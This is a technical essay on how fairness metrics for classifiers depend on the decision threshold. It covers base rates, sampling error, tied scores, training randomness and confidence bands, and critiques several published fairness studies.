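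An analyst who tests only a threshold of 2 will find perfect equality of opportunity. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, point out that parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at others. Parity is also easily lost here, because the gap changes fastest near the threshold where it is zero. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.75 produces a gap of −0.033. In the shifted example, an equal step from 1.75 to 1.5 changes the gap by only 0.006, because the curve is level at its trough.

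This example also breaks Scanlan's pattern. As the threshold rises from 1 to 2, fewer people pass, but the ratio of the groups' TPRs rises from 0.89 to 1, which is parity.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar result for selection rates. In its model, candidates in groups A and B have the same distribution of true quality. A recruiter estimates each candidate's quality with random noise that averages zero in both groups but varies more in group A. If the recruiter selects fewer than half of all candidates, taking those with the highest estimates, group A has the higher selection rate. If the recruiter selects more than half, group B does, and at exactly half the rates are equal.

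Which group is selected more often at a high threshold depends on whether the scores are adjusted for noise. A recruiter who knew how noisy each group's estimates were could replace each estimate with the candidate's expected quality, which pulls noisy estimates strongly towards the average. Emelianov and colleagues prove that ranking people by expected quality reverses the gap. In one of their numerical settings, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in group A and 0.2 in group B. With a threshold one point above average quality, the recruiter would select about 38% of group A and 16% of group B using raw estimates, but less than 0.1% of group A and 15% of group B using expected quality.

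Calibrated scores behave like expected quality, so they spread out less when the model has less information. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this by degrading their model for Black defendants. They merge larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk people and give everyone in a set its average score. The scores stay calibrated but move towards the group's base rate of about 21%. That is below the detention threshold of 25%, so more people fall under the threshold as the sets grow, and the group's false positive rate falls. It matches the rate for white defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants has dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, which means the model is barely better than chance for them.

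### Where balanced accuracy peaks

Balanced accuracy also depends on a gap between two shares above the threshold, except that the gap is between positives and negatives:

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (TPR − FPR)/2

Its curve therefore starts at 0.5, rises and returns to 0.5. It peaks where the positives and negatives have equal density, or at one of those points if there are several. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) show in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* that a score that ranks people by the ratio of the two densities is the best possible for this purpose. Rescaling a score without changing the ranking moves the peak along the axis but does not change its height.

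Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove that the gap in selection rates equals 1 − 2e, where e is the balanced error (1 − balanced accuracy) of using the decisions to guess people's groups. Suppose we guess that everyone the employer selects at a cutoff of 0.5 is privileged and everyone it rejects is unprivileged. We would be right for 50% of the privileged group and 77.5% of the unprivileged group, so the balanced error is 0.3625, and 1 − 2 × 0.3625 = 0.275, the size of the statistical parity difference. The larger the gap, the more accurately we can guess people's groups from the decisions.

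For a calibrated score, the peak of balanced accuracy lies at the base rate. The employer has 400 truly positive and 600 truly negative applicants, a base rate of 0.40. Out of every 100 people with a score of 0.3, 30 are positive and 70 are negative. Raising the threshold past them costs 30/400 = 7.5 points of true positive rate and gains 70/600 = 11.7 points of true negative rate, so balanced accuracy rises. For 100 people with a score of 0.5, the cost is 12.5 points and the gain only 8.3, so it falls. At a score of 0.4, the cost and the gain are both 10 points. In general, with a base rate π, the two sides balance when

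s/π = (1 − s)/(1 − π)

and the only solution is s = π.

Menon and Williamson reach the same answer through costs. If a missed positive costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c, the best threshold on the true probability is c. When c equals the base rate, the total cost is a multiple of the balanced error, so a threshold at the base rate minimizes both. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) proves a version for any number of classes, in which the best choice is the class whose probability is largest relative to its base rate. The result requires accurate probabilities and the same class proportions in training and use.

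McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested the rule on TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained network that takes a labelled dataset as input and makes predictions without further training. On one dataset, they varied the share of positives in the examples given to the network from 5% to 50%, and the best threshold moved with it. Across 11 datasets, with shares from 5% to 30%, replacing a threshold of 0.5 with the base rate raised average balanced accuracy from 0.710 to 0.793. On the Adult census data, balanced accuracy rose from 0.665 to 0.795. It rose only from 0.500 to 0.504 on a dataset where the score carried hardly any information, because balanced accuracy was about the same at every threshold.

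The rule explains why balanced accuracy in the medical expenditure tutorial peaked at a threshold of 0.19, close to the base rate of about 17%. An exact match is unlikely in a finite sample because the curve is nearly flat around its peak, so small errors can move the highest point. Balanced accuracy for the tutorial's reweighed model peaked at 0.22, although reweighing doesn't change the overall base rate.

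If a score is calibrated within each group, each group's balanced accuracy peaks at a threshold equal to its base rate. For the employer, the peaks would be at 0.25 for the unprivileged group, 0.50 for the privileged group and 0.40 for everyone together. A common threshold of 0.40 would be too strict to maximise balanced accuracy in the unprivileged group and too lenient to do so in the privileged group.

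### How base rates affect selection rates

A group's selection rate combines its error rates with its base rate:

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, the statistical parity difference simplifies to

(π_u − π_p) × (TPR − FPR)

Since TPR − FPR equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, the gap is then largest where balanced accuracy peaks. The threshold that best separates positives from negatives also brings the gap closest to the difference in base rates. If statistical parity is worst near that threshold, the difference in base rates may be the only cause.

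When the groups differ in both base rates and error rates, each difference contributes to the gap. The employer's base rates are 0.25 for the unprivileged group and 0.50 for the privileged group. At a cutoff of 0.5, the privileged group's TPR is 0.80 and its FPR is 0.20. If the unprivileged group had the same error rates, the statistical parity difference would be the difference in base rates times the difference between TPR and FPR, or −0.25 × 0.60 = −0.15. The actual difference is −0.275, and the other −0.125 comes from the unprivileged group's lower TPR and FPR.

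Base rates can also change after a model goes into use. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give the example of a hospital with a model from 2019, where disease has become much more common in one group of patients by 2023. They assume that, within each group, sick and healthy patients still look like the sick and healthy patients of earlier years. The scores within each outcome class then keep the same distribution, so each group's ROC curve stays the same, as do its TPR and FPR at every threshold. The equal opportunity and average odds differences therefore stay the same too. Each group's selection rate changes by the change in its base rate multiplied by TPR − FPR.

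Suppose the unprivileged group's base rate rises from 0.25 to 0.40 in the employer's next round of applicants. At a cutoff of 0.5, its selection rate becomes 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.30. The statistical parity difference shrinks from −0.275 to −0.20, and the disparate impact ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.60, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. At a cutoff of 0.3, where TPR − FPR is larger, the gap shrinks by more, from −0.30 to −0.21. Asiaee and Aryan prove that if selection rates are equal before such a change, they will be unequal afterwards unless the system's decisions are uninformative or the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly.

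The change also breaks calibration. Of the unprivileged applicants above 0.5, 80% would now do the job well, compared with 67% before, so their scores understate their chances. Balanced accuracy doesn't change when only the mix of positives and negatives does (*Performance metrics in machine learning*, 2026), so it stays the same within each group. It can still change for all applicants combined, because the unprivileged group now makes up a larger share of the positives. In the employer's case, it falls from 0.80 to 0.79.

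The assumption about stable scores is plausible when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same. It fails if a new screening programme brings in milder cases, which would lower the scores of patients who have the disease. It can also fail among the negatives, as in an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel. Prosecutors begin charging people with minor drug crimes, mostly in one group, and judges release the new defendants because they have a low risk of violence. If judges had been detaining 60 of the group's 300 defendants who would not reoffend, adding 100 of these low-risk defendants lowers the false positive rate from 20% to 15%. The fairness curve moves towards parity, even though the same 60 people are still in jail and the group is arguably worse off.

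## Why fairness can look unstable at mid-range thresholds

A fairness curve that peaks at mid-range thresholds can look like a sign of an erratic system. Oldfield and colleagues read it that way when they tested FairPrep, their framework for comparing methods that reduce bias by altering the training data. They describe fairness on the Adult census data as "highly unstable and threshold-dependent" and warn that this complicates deployment. Such a curve could come from a real gap that is largest in the middle, sampling error, many people sharing the same score, or chance differences between training runs or data splits.

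### The FairPrep result

The Adult dataset has records for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. FairPrep trains a logistic regression on part of the data (70% in the example split, with 15% each for validation and testing) and computes its measures at 99 thresholds. Oldfield and colleagues report that the equal opportunity and average odds differences "fluctuate considerably, especially in mid-range thresholds". After reweighing, most measures stay closer to parity and balanced accuracy hardly changes, though the average odds difference still fluctuates somewhat.

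FairPrep includes five datasets, but the published curves cover only the Adult dataset and one type of model. Oldfield and colleagues do not describe uncertainty bands or repeated splits, although they warn in their introduction that different ways of splitting data can substantially change reported performance.

They write that disparate impact is "closer to zero" after reweighing, but parity for the disparate impact ratio is 1, and their results table uses the ratio. The description makes sense only if the curve shows a distance from parity, such as the IBM tutorial's 1 − min(DI, 1/DI). Neither the text nor the figure's caption specifies which form the curve uses.

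They also report that the Theil index rises sharply at "more lenient" thresholds. If "lenient" means a low threshold, the formula gives the opposite result. With Adult's base rate of 24%, the index is about 0.03 when the classifier selects everyone and 0.27 when it selects no one. The index must therefore rise towards the strict end for any model, even one that treats the groups identically.

### How large a gap chance can produce

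A test set is a sample, so a group's measured TPR differs by chance from the TPR the model would have on the whole population. The standard error is the typical size of such a deviation. For the TPR gap, it is

√( TPR_u(1 − TPR_u)/n_u + TPR_p(1 − TPR_p)/n_p )

where n_u and n_p are the numbers of truly positive people in the unprivileged and privileged groups. The smaller group contributes most of the error. If it has 50 truly positive people, each of them moves its TPR by 2 percentage points.

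For Adult, FairPrep's table lists a ratio of 0.360 and a difference of −0.195, which imply base rates of about 30% and 11%. These match the 31% for men and 11% for women in Towards Data Science's *Reweighing the Adult Dataset to Make it “Discrimination-Free”*, so the groups are men and women. Adult therefore has about 1,800 truly positive women and 9,900 truly positive men, and a 15% test set has about 270 of these women and 1,480 of these men.

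| TPR in both groups | Standard error with 50 and 500 positives | Standard error with 270 and 1,480 positives (Adult) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.074 | 0.033 |
| 0.80 | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. On Adult, that makes the TPR gap uncertain by about ±0.065 where the TPR is near one half, but by only ±0.03 where it is 0.95. Sampling error is thus largest in the middle of the curve, which is also where a real gap tends to be largest. (The middle here means a TPR of one half, which may not fall at a threshold of 0.5.)

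Sampling error would make the equal opportunity difference the most erratic of the three metrics. The statistical parity difference is the steadiest, with an uncertainty of at most about ±0.024, because it uses everyone in each group (about 2,460 women and 4,870 men). The average odds difference falls in between, at about ±0.034 when the TPR is 0.5 and the FPR is 0.2.

Plotting the absolute value of the gap biases it upward. If one group has 50 positives, the other has 500, and both have a true positive rate (TPR) of one half, the signed TPR gap averages zero over many samples, but its absolute value averages about 0.06. The same bias inflates single-number summaries that add up absolute gaps.

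### Why noise can look like a trend

A threshold sweep measures the same people at every threshold, so noise shifts whole stretches of the curve together rather than producing the jagged, independent jumps readers often expect. Suppose a test set happens to contain too few strong candidates from the unprivileged group. The group's measured TPR will then be too low at every threshold those missing candidates would have cleared.

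If a group's TPR is p at one threshold and q at a higher one, the correlation between the two errors is

√( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

For TPRs of 0.55 and 0.50, the correlation is 0.90. It is still 0.43 for TPRs of 0.70 and 0.30.

On the Adult dataset, suppose about 1% of the truly positive people in each group have scores between one threshold and the next. Chance then typically changes the gap by about 0.7 percentage points per step, which is too small to look like noise on most plots, and by about 2 points over ten steps. The plot can therefore show a gentle rise and fall of 2 to 4 points where the true gap is constant.

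Sampling noise in the gap, like a real gap, is zero at both ends of the threshold range and can appear only in between. When two groups have 50 and 500 positives drawn from identical score distributions, the largest gap at any threshold averages about 0.13. An analyst who reports the gap at the worst threshold will therefore usually find one even when the groups' underlying distributions don't differ.

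The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test allows for this search. For two groups with the same score distribution, the largest gap exceeds

1.36 × √(1/n_u + 1/n_p)

in about 5% of samples. The limit is 0.20 with 50 and 500 positives, and 0.09 on Adult.

### The gap on Adult is real

A logistic regression trained on the simplified version of Adult in IBM's toolkit has its best balanced accuracy at a threshold of about 0.27. With a 70/15/15 split, the TPR gap (equal opportunity difference) at that threshold is −0.307 on the validation set and −0.400 on the test set. Both are more than three times the limit of 0.09 in magnitude.

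The gap is zero at both ends of the threshold range, so it must grow and shrink again in between. Much of what Oldfield and colleagues call instability is probably this rise and fall, which would recur in almost any large sample from the same population. The equal opportunity difference on Adult depends strongly on the threshold, but a quantity can do so and still be reproducible.

Sampling error also affects the measured gap. The gap differs by 0.093 between the two sets, although the model and threshold are the same. The standard error of that difference is at most 0.047, so the difference is about two standard errors, near the limit of what chance would explain. An analyst with only one of the sets could easily misjudge the size of the gap, though not its direction.

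### Ratios are noisiest at high thresholds

The disparate impact ratio behaves differently. Suppose a high threshold selects 2% of 500 people in the unprivileged group and 4% of 5,000 in the privileged group, which is 10 people and 200 people. The ratio is 0.5. Because a ratio's errors multiply, the usual method computes the standard error of its logarithm:

√( 1/10 − 1/500 + 1/200 − 1/5,000 ) = 0.32

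The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.27 to 0.94. It contains 0.8, so these data can't show whether the system would pass the four-fifths rule in the long run. Six more selections from the smaller group would bring the measured ratio to 0.8.

At a threshold that selects 2% of one group and 4% of the other, the selection-rate ratio is 0.5 and the statistical parity difference is −0.02 ± 0.013. On a typical plot, the difference curve looks stable there while the ratio curve fluctuates. At a lower threshold that selects 30% and 60% of the same groups, the ratio is also 0.5, but its interval is only 0.44 to 0.57.

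The precision of the ratio of selection rates depends largely on how many people are selected from the smaller group. If no one in that group is selected, the ratio is zero, or undefined if no one in the privileged group is selected either. A small group can therefore cause both mid-range fluctuation in a difference and large swings in a ratio near the top of the threshold range.

### Steps caused by shared scores

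A fairness curve moves in steps, which are small only if few people share a score. When many do, their classifications all change at once as the threshold passes that score. This could well affect FairPrep, which runs on IBM's toolkit. The toolkit offers two versions of the Adult dataset. The full version drops 3,620 people with missing entries and keeps 45,222. The simplified version keeps all 48,842 but records only sex, race, decade of age and years of education, so many people have identical records and get the same score. The counts in FairPrep's table add up to 48,842, which suggests that Oldfield and colleagues used the simplified version.

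That version has two categories for sex, two for race, seven for age and nine for education, so it allows at most 2 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 252 combinations. A logistic regression gives everyone with the same combination the same score. In a test set of 7,326 people, an average of 29 people would share each score, and many more would share the scores of common combinations.

If the model uses sex as an input, each of these blocks also consists entirely of men or women. Raising the threshold past a block of women lowers the women's rates but not the men's. If the next block is men, passing it moves the gap back. A block with 27 of the 270 truly positive women would change the TPR gap by 10 percentage points in a single step. The gap would therefore zigzag across the thresholds where most people's scores lie.

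A larger test set would still show these jumps, because each combination of feature values makes up a fairly stable share of the population. They matter in practice because moving the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 could change the outcome for hundreds of people, or for no one. With the full version of Adult, which adds occupation, working hours and other details, far fewer people would share a score, so the jumps would be much smaller.

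### Variation between training runs and splits

The discussion so far treats the model as fixed, but retraining it can also move the curve. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) studies how much it moves for neural networks. Training starts from random initial weights and shuffles the data before each pass, or epoch, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

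Ganesh and colleagues trained small networks on three tasks. The main task was predicting income from US census survey data, with sex as the protected attribute. They kept the training, validation and test split fixed throughout. They ran three experiments of 50 runs each, varying only the initial weights, only the data order, or both. They measured fairness as the average of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps.

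Fairness varied widely between runs, while the F1 score, a measure of overall performance, varied much less. Changing only the data order produced about as much variation in fairness as changing both the data order and the initial weights, while changing only the initial weights produced little. Fairness also moved up and down between epochs of a single run, long after accuracy had settled. When different runs used the same data order, their fairness rose and fell together, with an average correlation of about 0.94.

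Ganesh and colleagues trace the variation to under-represented groups, because predictions for these groups change more during training. A network's most recent updates affect its predictions most, so a group's results depend partly on which examples came last. The researchers could raise or lower the fairness gap by choosing the data order for one epoch, with little effect on overall performance. A developer could use the same method to make a model pass an audit.

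Their results concern final decisions rather than whole curves, but the effect on a sweep follows from how retraining changes scores. It shifts them slightly, so only people with scores near the threshold get a different decision. Suppose 15% of a group's true positives and false negatives combined have scores within a particular tenth of the range. If a new run lowers all their scores by 0.02, the group's TPR at a threshold in that region falls by 3 percentage points. At a threshold with hardly anyone nearby, the TPR stays almost the same.

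In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) study the same problem through the Rashomon set, which is all the models that are about equally accurate on a task. They derive the probability that a person's prediction differs between models in the set, and find that it depends on how certain the prediction is. They also show that a model picked at random from the set is much less fair than the fairest one in it. Developers can therefore search the set for a fairer model without losing much accuracy, but an unusually good curve from one training run may be partly due to luck.

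Random initial weights and data order can't explain the FairPrep curves, because a logistic regression normally has a single best solution that training reaches from any starting point. Which people are in the training set can still matter. Ganesh and colleagues cite earlier work by Friedler and colleagues, which found that data splitting notably affected measured fairness. But Adult's training set has about 1,260 women whose true label is positive, so the effect on a model with few inputs is probably modest.

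### Checks that tell the causes apart

Each cause responds to a different experiment:

| Cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real gap | Measure the curve on new test data | The rise and fall recurs at about the same thresholds |
| Sampling error | Put a confidence band around the curve | The bumps fit inside the band and move in new test data |
| Shared scores | Count the people at each score | Jumps line up with large blocks and persist in larger samples |
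| Training variation | Retrain with new seeds or new training samples | The curve moves although the test set is the same |

The usual way to make a confidence band is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst repeats this at least 1,000 times, recomputes the whole curve each time, and marks the range that contains the middle 95% of the values at each threshold. *Nonparametric Covariate Adjustment for Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2009) tests this method on simulated data for a type of ROC curve that adjusts for other variables. With only 40 cases in each class, the bootstrap bands were on average close to the true ones.

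That band is valid for one threshold at a time. A reader who scans the whole curve for a gap is more likely to find one by chance, and so needs a wider band that contains the entire true curve 95% of the time. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves and Confidence Bands for Support Vector Machines* (2018) builds such a band by widening it at every point until at least 95% of the bootstrap curves lie entirely inside it. Based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit, the band for Adult's TPR gap would likely be about ±0.09 for the whole curve, compared with ±0.065 for a single threshold in the middle.

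Resampling has to reflect how the data arose. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of face recognition, uses 2,000 bootstrap samples and resamples people rather than individual comparisons, because comparisons involving the same person are related. It also recomputes the operating threshold in each sample. A threshold chosen for its balanced accuracy must be recomputed too, because holding it fixed leaves out the uncertainty about where balanced accuracy peaks.

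A band can also be too narrow because of how the analyst draws the samples. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) compares ROC curves for young, middle-aged and old people, drawing 860 people at random from each group 100 times. The old group's curve is clearly worse, while the bands for the other two overlap. But 860 people is 80% of the old group, so any two selections from it share most of their members. If nobody appears twice in a selection, the spread between selections should be only about half the true standard error, so the old group's band should be about twice as wide.

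Face recognition adds a further complication because its scores measure the similarity of two images, and each image takes part in many comparisons. *Assessing Uncertainty in Similarity Scoring* (Conti and Clémençon, 2024) develops the theory of confidence bands for ROC curves built from such scores and for fairness measures based on those curves. Their companion paper, *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition*, explains that the ordinary bootstrap isn't valid here. Drawing images with replacement can, for instance, pair an image with a copy of itself, which produces a perfect but uninformative match. They correct for this by recentring the bootstrap results. Classifiers that give each person one score, like those for Adult, don't have this problem.

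If the model stays fixed, none of these bands includes variation from training. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) distinguishes the fairness of one model from the fairness of the process that generated its training data. An organisation auditing a model already in use needs the first, and resampling the test set is enough. An organisation that retrains its model every month, and wants to know whether the data will keep producing unfair models, needs something closer to the second. It could resample the training data and refit the model each time, but this may take a lot of computation. The paper instead estimates the fairness of the underlying process directly, with a correction for errors in the fitted model.

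Adding every source of uncertainty can be the less cautious choice. Rudoler and colleagues cite Huang and Hooker's work on audits of fixed insurance-pricing algorithms, where assuming sampling variability that didn't apply widened the uncertainty and hid discrimination.

Repeated random splits vary the training set and the test set together. The spread of the curves shows how far a benchmark based on one split could mislead. Anything unusual about the full dataset will still appear in an average of 30 splits, because they all reuse the same people. For neural networks, Ganesh and colleagues suggest using the variation between epochs of one run as a substitute for many runs, which would take more compute.

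### Whether reweighing makes the curves more stable

Reweighing clearly makes the gap smaller in the FairPrep results. Oldfield and colleagues' table shows perfect parity for the reweighed training data, but this isn't evidence of a smaller gap in the results, because the weights guarantee it. Whether reweighing also makes the curves more stable depends on what "stable" means.

A correction probably makes fairness depend less on the threshold because it narrows the gap between groups. In the earlier example with normal distributions, the unprivileged group's scores were half a point lower and the TPR gap peaked at 0.197. Moving the threshold from 1.75 to 3 changed the gap by 0.105. If a correction halves the shift to a quarter of a point, the gap peaks at about 0.10, and the same move changes it by 0.046. The whole curve moves closer to zero and becomes flatter, which helps anyone who may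 have to change the threshold later.

Shared scores could add to the effect. If reweighing leads the model to put little weight on sex, men and women of the same race, age and education will have nearly the same score. Their blocks will then cross the threshold almost together, so the jumps they cause in the gap will partly cancel.

If "stable" means that the measured curve would look much the same on another sample, the FairPrep results provide no evidence that reweighing improves stability. Reweighing changes the training data but leaves the test set with the same 270 or so truly positive women. The TPR gap is still uncertain by up to ±0.065, which is enough to obscure which group has the lower TPR when the gap is only a few percentage points. The fluctuations that remain in the average odds difference after reweighing may be little more than sampling error. In IBM's medical tutorial, the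 equal opportunity difference changed less between the validation and test sets after reweighing (by 0.03, compared with 0.06 before), but chance could easily explain both changes.

Reweighing could make the model itself more variable. On Adult, each woman with a positive label in the training set has a weight of about 2.2, so the model relies more heavily on a fairly small number of people. Ganesh and colleagues found that wide variation between runs of neural networks persisted after reweighing and after two other bias-reduction methods.

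A sound test of stability would train both models on the same 50 or so random splits and compare how widely each model's curves spread at every threshold. A narrower spread would show greater stability regardless of how close the curves are to zero, since that distance measures only the size of the gap.

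## How a single threshold distorts comparisons between models and between metrics

Comparing two models at the same cutoff is valid only if the cutoff means the same thing for both. Suppose a vendor offers the employer a rescaled model that raises each of the original model's scores to the power 0.576. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.5 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.67, but all 1,000 applicants stay in the same order. At a cutoff of 0.5, the original model selects 390 people and has an equal opportunity difference of −0.20, while the rescaled model selects 580 and has a difference of −0.10. The rescaled model appears to halve the gap, but either model can reproduce the other's decisions exactly with a different cutoff.

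### Methods compared at different operating points

Published comparisons have the same problem when methods choose their cutoffs by different rules. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits mainly to test whether missing data on race and sex changes the method an audit recommends. The simulations used four tasks built from US census survey data, with 28 ways of splitting the data by year or state and five random seeds. Each audit compared an ordinary model with reweighing, two ways of mixing training cases, and threshold optimisation, which gives each group its own cutoffs so that true and false positive rates are roughly equal across groups. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning an audit with complete labels but a new seed and sample changed it in 54%.

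The threshold result concerns accuracy. Compared with the ordinary model, threshold optimisation lost this many percentage points on average:

| | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Worst-off subgroup by race and sex | 13.3 | 3.2 |

The columns differ so much because threshold optimisation chose its cutoffs to maximise balanced accuracy, while every other method used its model's default cutoff. Similarly, lowering the employer's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 with the same model reduces plain accuracy from 0.81 to 0.76 but balanced accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.79. Tomar concludes that much of the worst-off subgroup's apparent loss comes from the change in cutoff.

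The correction also weakens another of the audit's findings. Among cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, Tomar counted how often it also harmed people at the intersection of the two, by widening the gap between those subgroups or lowering accuracy for the worst-off one. Threshold optimisation did so in 94.2% of cases using plain accuracy and 74.6% using balanced accuracy. The corresponding figures for two ordinary models that differed only in their seeds were 55.0% and 50.2%, so threshold optimisation still caused harm more often than a change of seed, but by a smaller margin under balanced accuracy.

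Balanced accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem because it also varies with the cutoff, although Tomar treats it as unaffected. The ordinary model's balanced accuracy at its default cutoff may be well below its peak, whereas threshold optimisation selects cutoffs to give the highest balanced accuracy its constraint allows. If the ordinary model also used its best cutoff, the population's loss of 5.7 points would probably be larger. Neither column therefore isolates the loss caused by equalising error rates.

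The same mismatch affects which methods the audit can recommend, because one of its rules accepts only methods whose plain accuracy is within one percentage point of the ordinary model's. Of the cases where threshold optimisation narrowed a gap, 1.7% met that condition, and some of the rest may have failed only because the cutoff had moved. Among the 256 that passed, the rate of harm to subgroups was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish from the 55.0% baseline.

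*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) may have a similar problem. In eight settings, it compares models trained with scikit-learn's defaults against Fairlearn's threshold optimiser, which again chooses thresholds for balanced accuracy. The default models normally classify at 0.5, so a difference in plain accuracy would reflect both the fairness constraint and the change in threshold. The optimiser's results also varied between otherwise identical runs. It can choose at random between thresholds when it classifies people, and the study did not fix the seed for that step.

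### Parity from a nearly constant classifier

A classifier that gives everyone the same label has no gap between groups, so a method can appear fairer by moving closer to giving everyone the same label. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* gives an example in a sensitivity test of SAFER, a training method that penalises unfairness towards small subgroups. The fairness measure compares each subgroup's TPR with everyone else's. It counts only the part of the gap that chance can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a 95% interval, and averages these distances over the subgroups.

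The test retrained SAFER for nine thresholds on three datasets, with five seeds each, and compared it with an ordinary model at the same threshold. These are the results on COMPAS, the dataset about reoffending:

| Threshold | SAFER's accuracy | Change in unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | −0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | −0.089 |
| 0.4 | 0.535 | −0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0.631 | −0.084 |
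| 0.6 | 0.531 | −0.069 |
| 0.7 | 0.510 | −0.078 |
| 0.8 | 0.505 | −0.051 |
| 0.9 | 0.502 | −0.011 |

Half the people in this version of COMPAS reoffended, so giving everyone the same label would yield an accuracy of 0.500. The paper dismisses thresholds below 0.3 because they do no better than this, but accuracy is also 0.500 at 0.3. SAFER reduces unfairness slightly more at 0.3 than at 0.5, but it appears to do so by labelling nearly everyone a likely reoffender. The paper concludes that the benefit persists across "operationally meaningful thresholds", yet on COMPAS accuracy exceeds 0.54 only at a threshold of 0.5.

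SAFER's scores remain informative at a threshold of 0.3. Their log-loss, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, is 0.623, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5. The paper's main comparisons plot log-loss, which doesn't depend on a threshold, against unfairness at a threshold of 0.5. A model could therefore do well on both measures by keeping useful scores but pushing nearly all of them to one side of the cutoff. SAFER's accuracy of 0.631 at 0.5 suggests that this did not happen on COMPAS in the main comparisons.

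Accuracy can make a poor threshold look good when the classes are unequal. On the Adult census data, where 75.2% of people are low earners, SAFER's accuracy is 0.762 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.696 at 0.1. But at 0.9 it is only one percentage point more accurate than a classifier that labels everyone a low earner. If it produces almost no false positives at that threshold, it finds about 4% of the high earners, and its balanced accuracy is 0.52. If it finds 95% of the high earners at 0.1, its balanced accuracy is about 0.78.

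The same issue arises in American discrimination law, where a plaintiff can propose a less discriminatory alternative to a firm's algorithm. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that selecting every applicant would clearly fail to meet the firm's business objectives. A low gap is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the classifier still serves its purpose.

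### Metrics that trade places

At a cutoff of 0.3, the employer's system has a TPR gap of 0.10 and an FPR gap of 0.20. At 0.5, the TPR gap is 0.20 and the FPR gap is 0.10. If an auditor allows gaps of up to 0.10, the system passes only on TPR at 0.3 and only on FPR at 0.5.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports such a reversal in face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The study applies FaceNet, a pretrained model, to Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. As the threshold rises, the FPR gap falls towards zero and the gap in false negative rates (1 − TPR) rises towards one. At a high threshold, a system could therefore look almost perfectly fair on the first measure and nearly as unfair as possible on the second.

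Alsayed groups people in this study by the initials of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z), not by demographic characteristics. The study is meant to show how metrics behave, and its results are not evidence of bias in face recognition.

The results are also inconsistent. The text describes a false negative gap that approaches one, while a summary table describes it as low and "relatively stable across thresholds". A gap near one would mean that the system rejects almost every genuine match in one group and almost none in another at the same threshold. Initials are unlikely to make that much difference, so either some group has very few genuine pairs or there is an error. Another table gives group A–F a false positive rate of 0.05, a false negative rate of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.90. Accuracy is a weighted average of the true positive and true negative rates, so it would have to be between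 0.95 and 0.97. The figures for the other three groups are also inconsistent.

Alsayed summarises the conflict with a Fairness Disagreement Index. For each pair of metrics, the index rescales both from 0 to 1 and takes the average difference between their values across groups. It averages this with the mean difference between the groups' ranks under the two metrics, then averages the results over all pairs. Zero means perfect agreement. Alsayed reports values of 1.14 to 1.10 at thresholds from 0.20 to 0.28 and interprets them as substantial disagreement.

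However, high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad, and the published formula doesn't reverse either scale to make them match. In Alsayed's table, A–F is the best-served group and S–Z the worst on accuracy, FPR and false negative rate. The formula as published gives an index of about 0.91 for these figures, but replacing accuracy with 1 − accuracy reduces it to about 0.02. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from the scales running in opposite directions. The arithmetic of score distributions is better evidence that the metric with the larger gap can change with the threshold, since the TPR and FPR gaps usually peak at different thresholds.

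### Comparing whole curves

Comparing methods at many thresholds avoids dependence on one cutoff. *CAFP*, the study that averages the scores a person would get as a member of each group, uses 25 thresholds for three datasets and three types of model. It plots balanced accuracy and the statistical parity difference for the original model, its own method and calibrated equalized odds, which also adjusts a trained model's output. In nearly all nine combinations of dataset and model, averaging keeps balanced accuracy close to the original model's and reduces the statistical parity difference across the range of thresholds. This is stronger evidence than a reduction at one cutoff, which could come from a lucky choice of threshold.

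The size of the benefit varies a good deal. The study's results at a single cutoff show these changes in the statistical parity difference:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.19 to −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.18 | −0.18 to −0.16 |
| COMPAS | −0.24 to −0.16 | −0.18 to −0.13 | −0.18 to −0.14 |
| German Credit | −0.11 to −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.04 |

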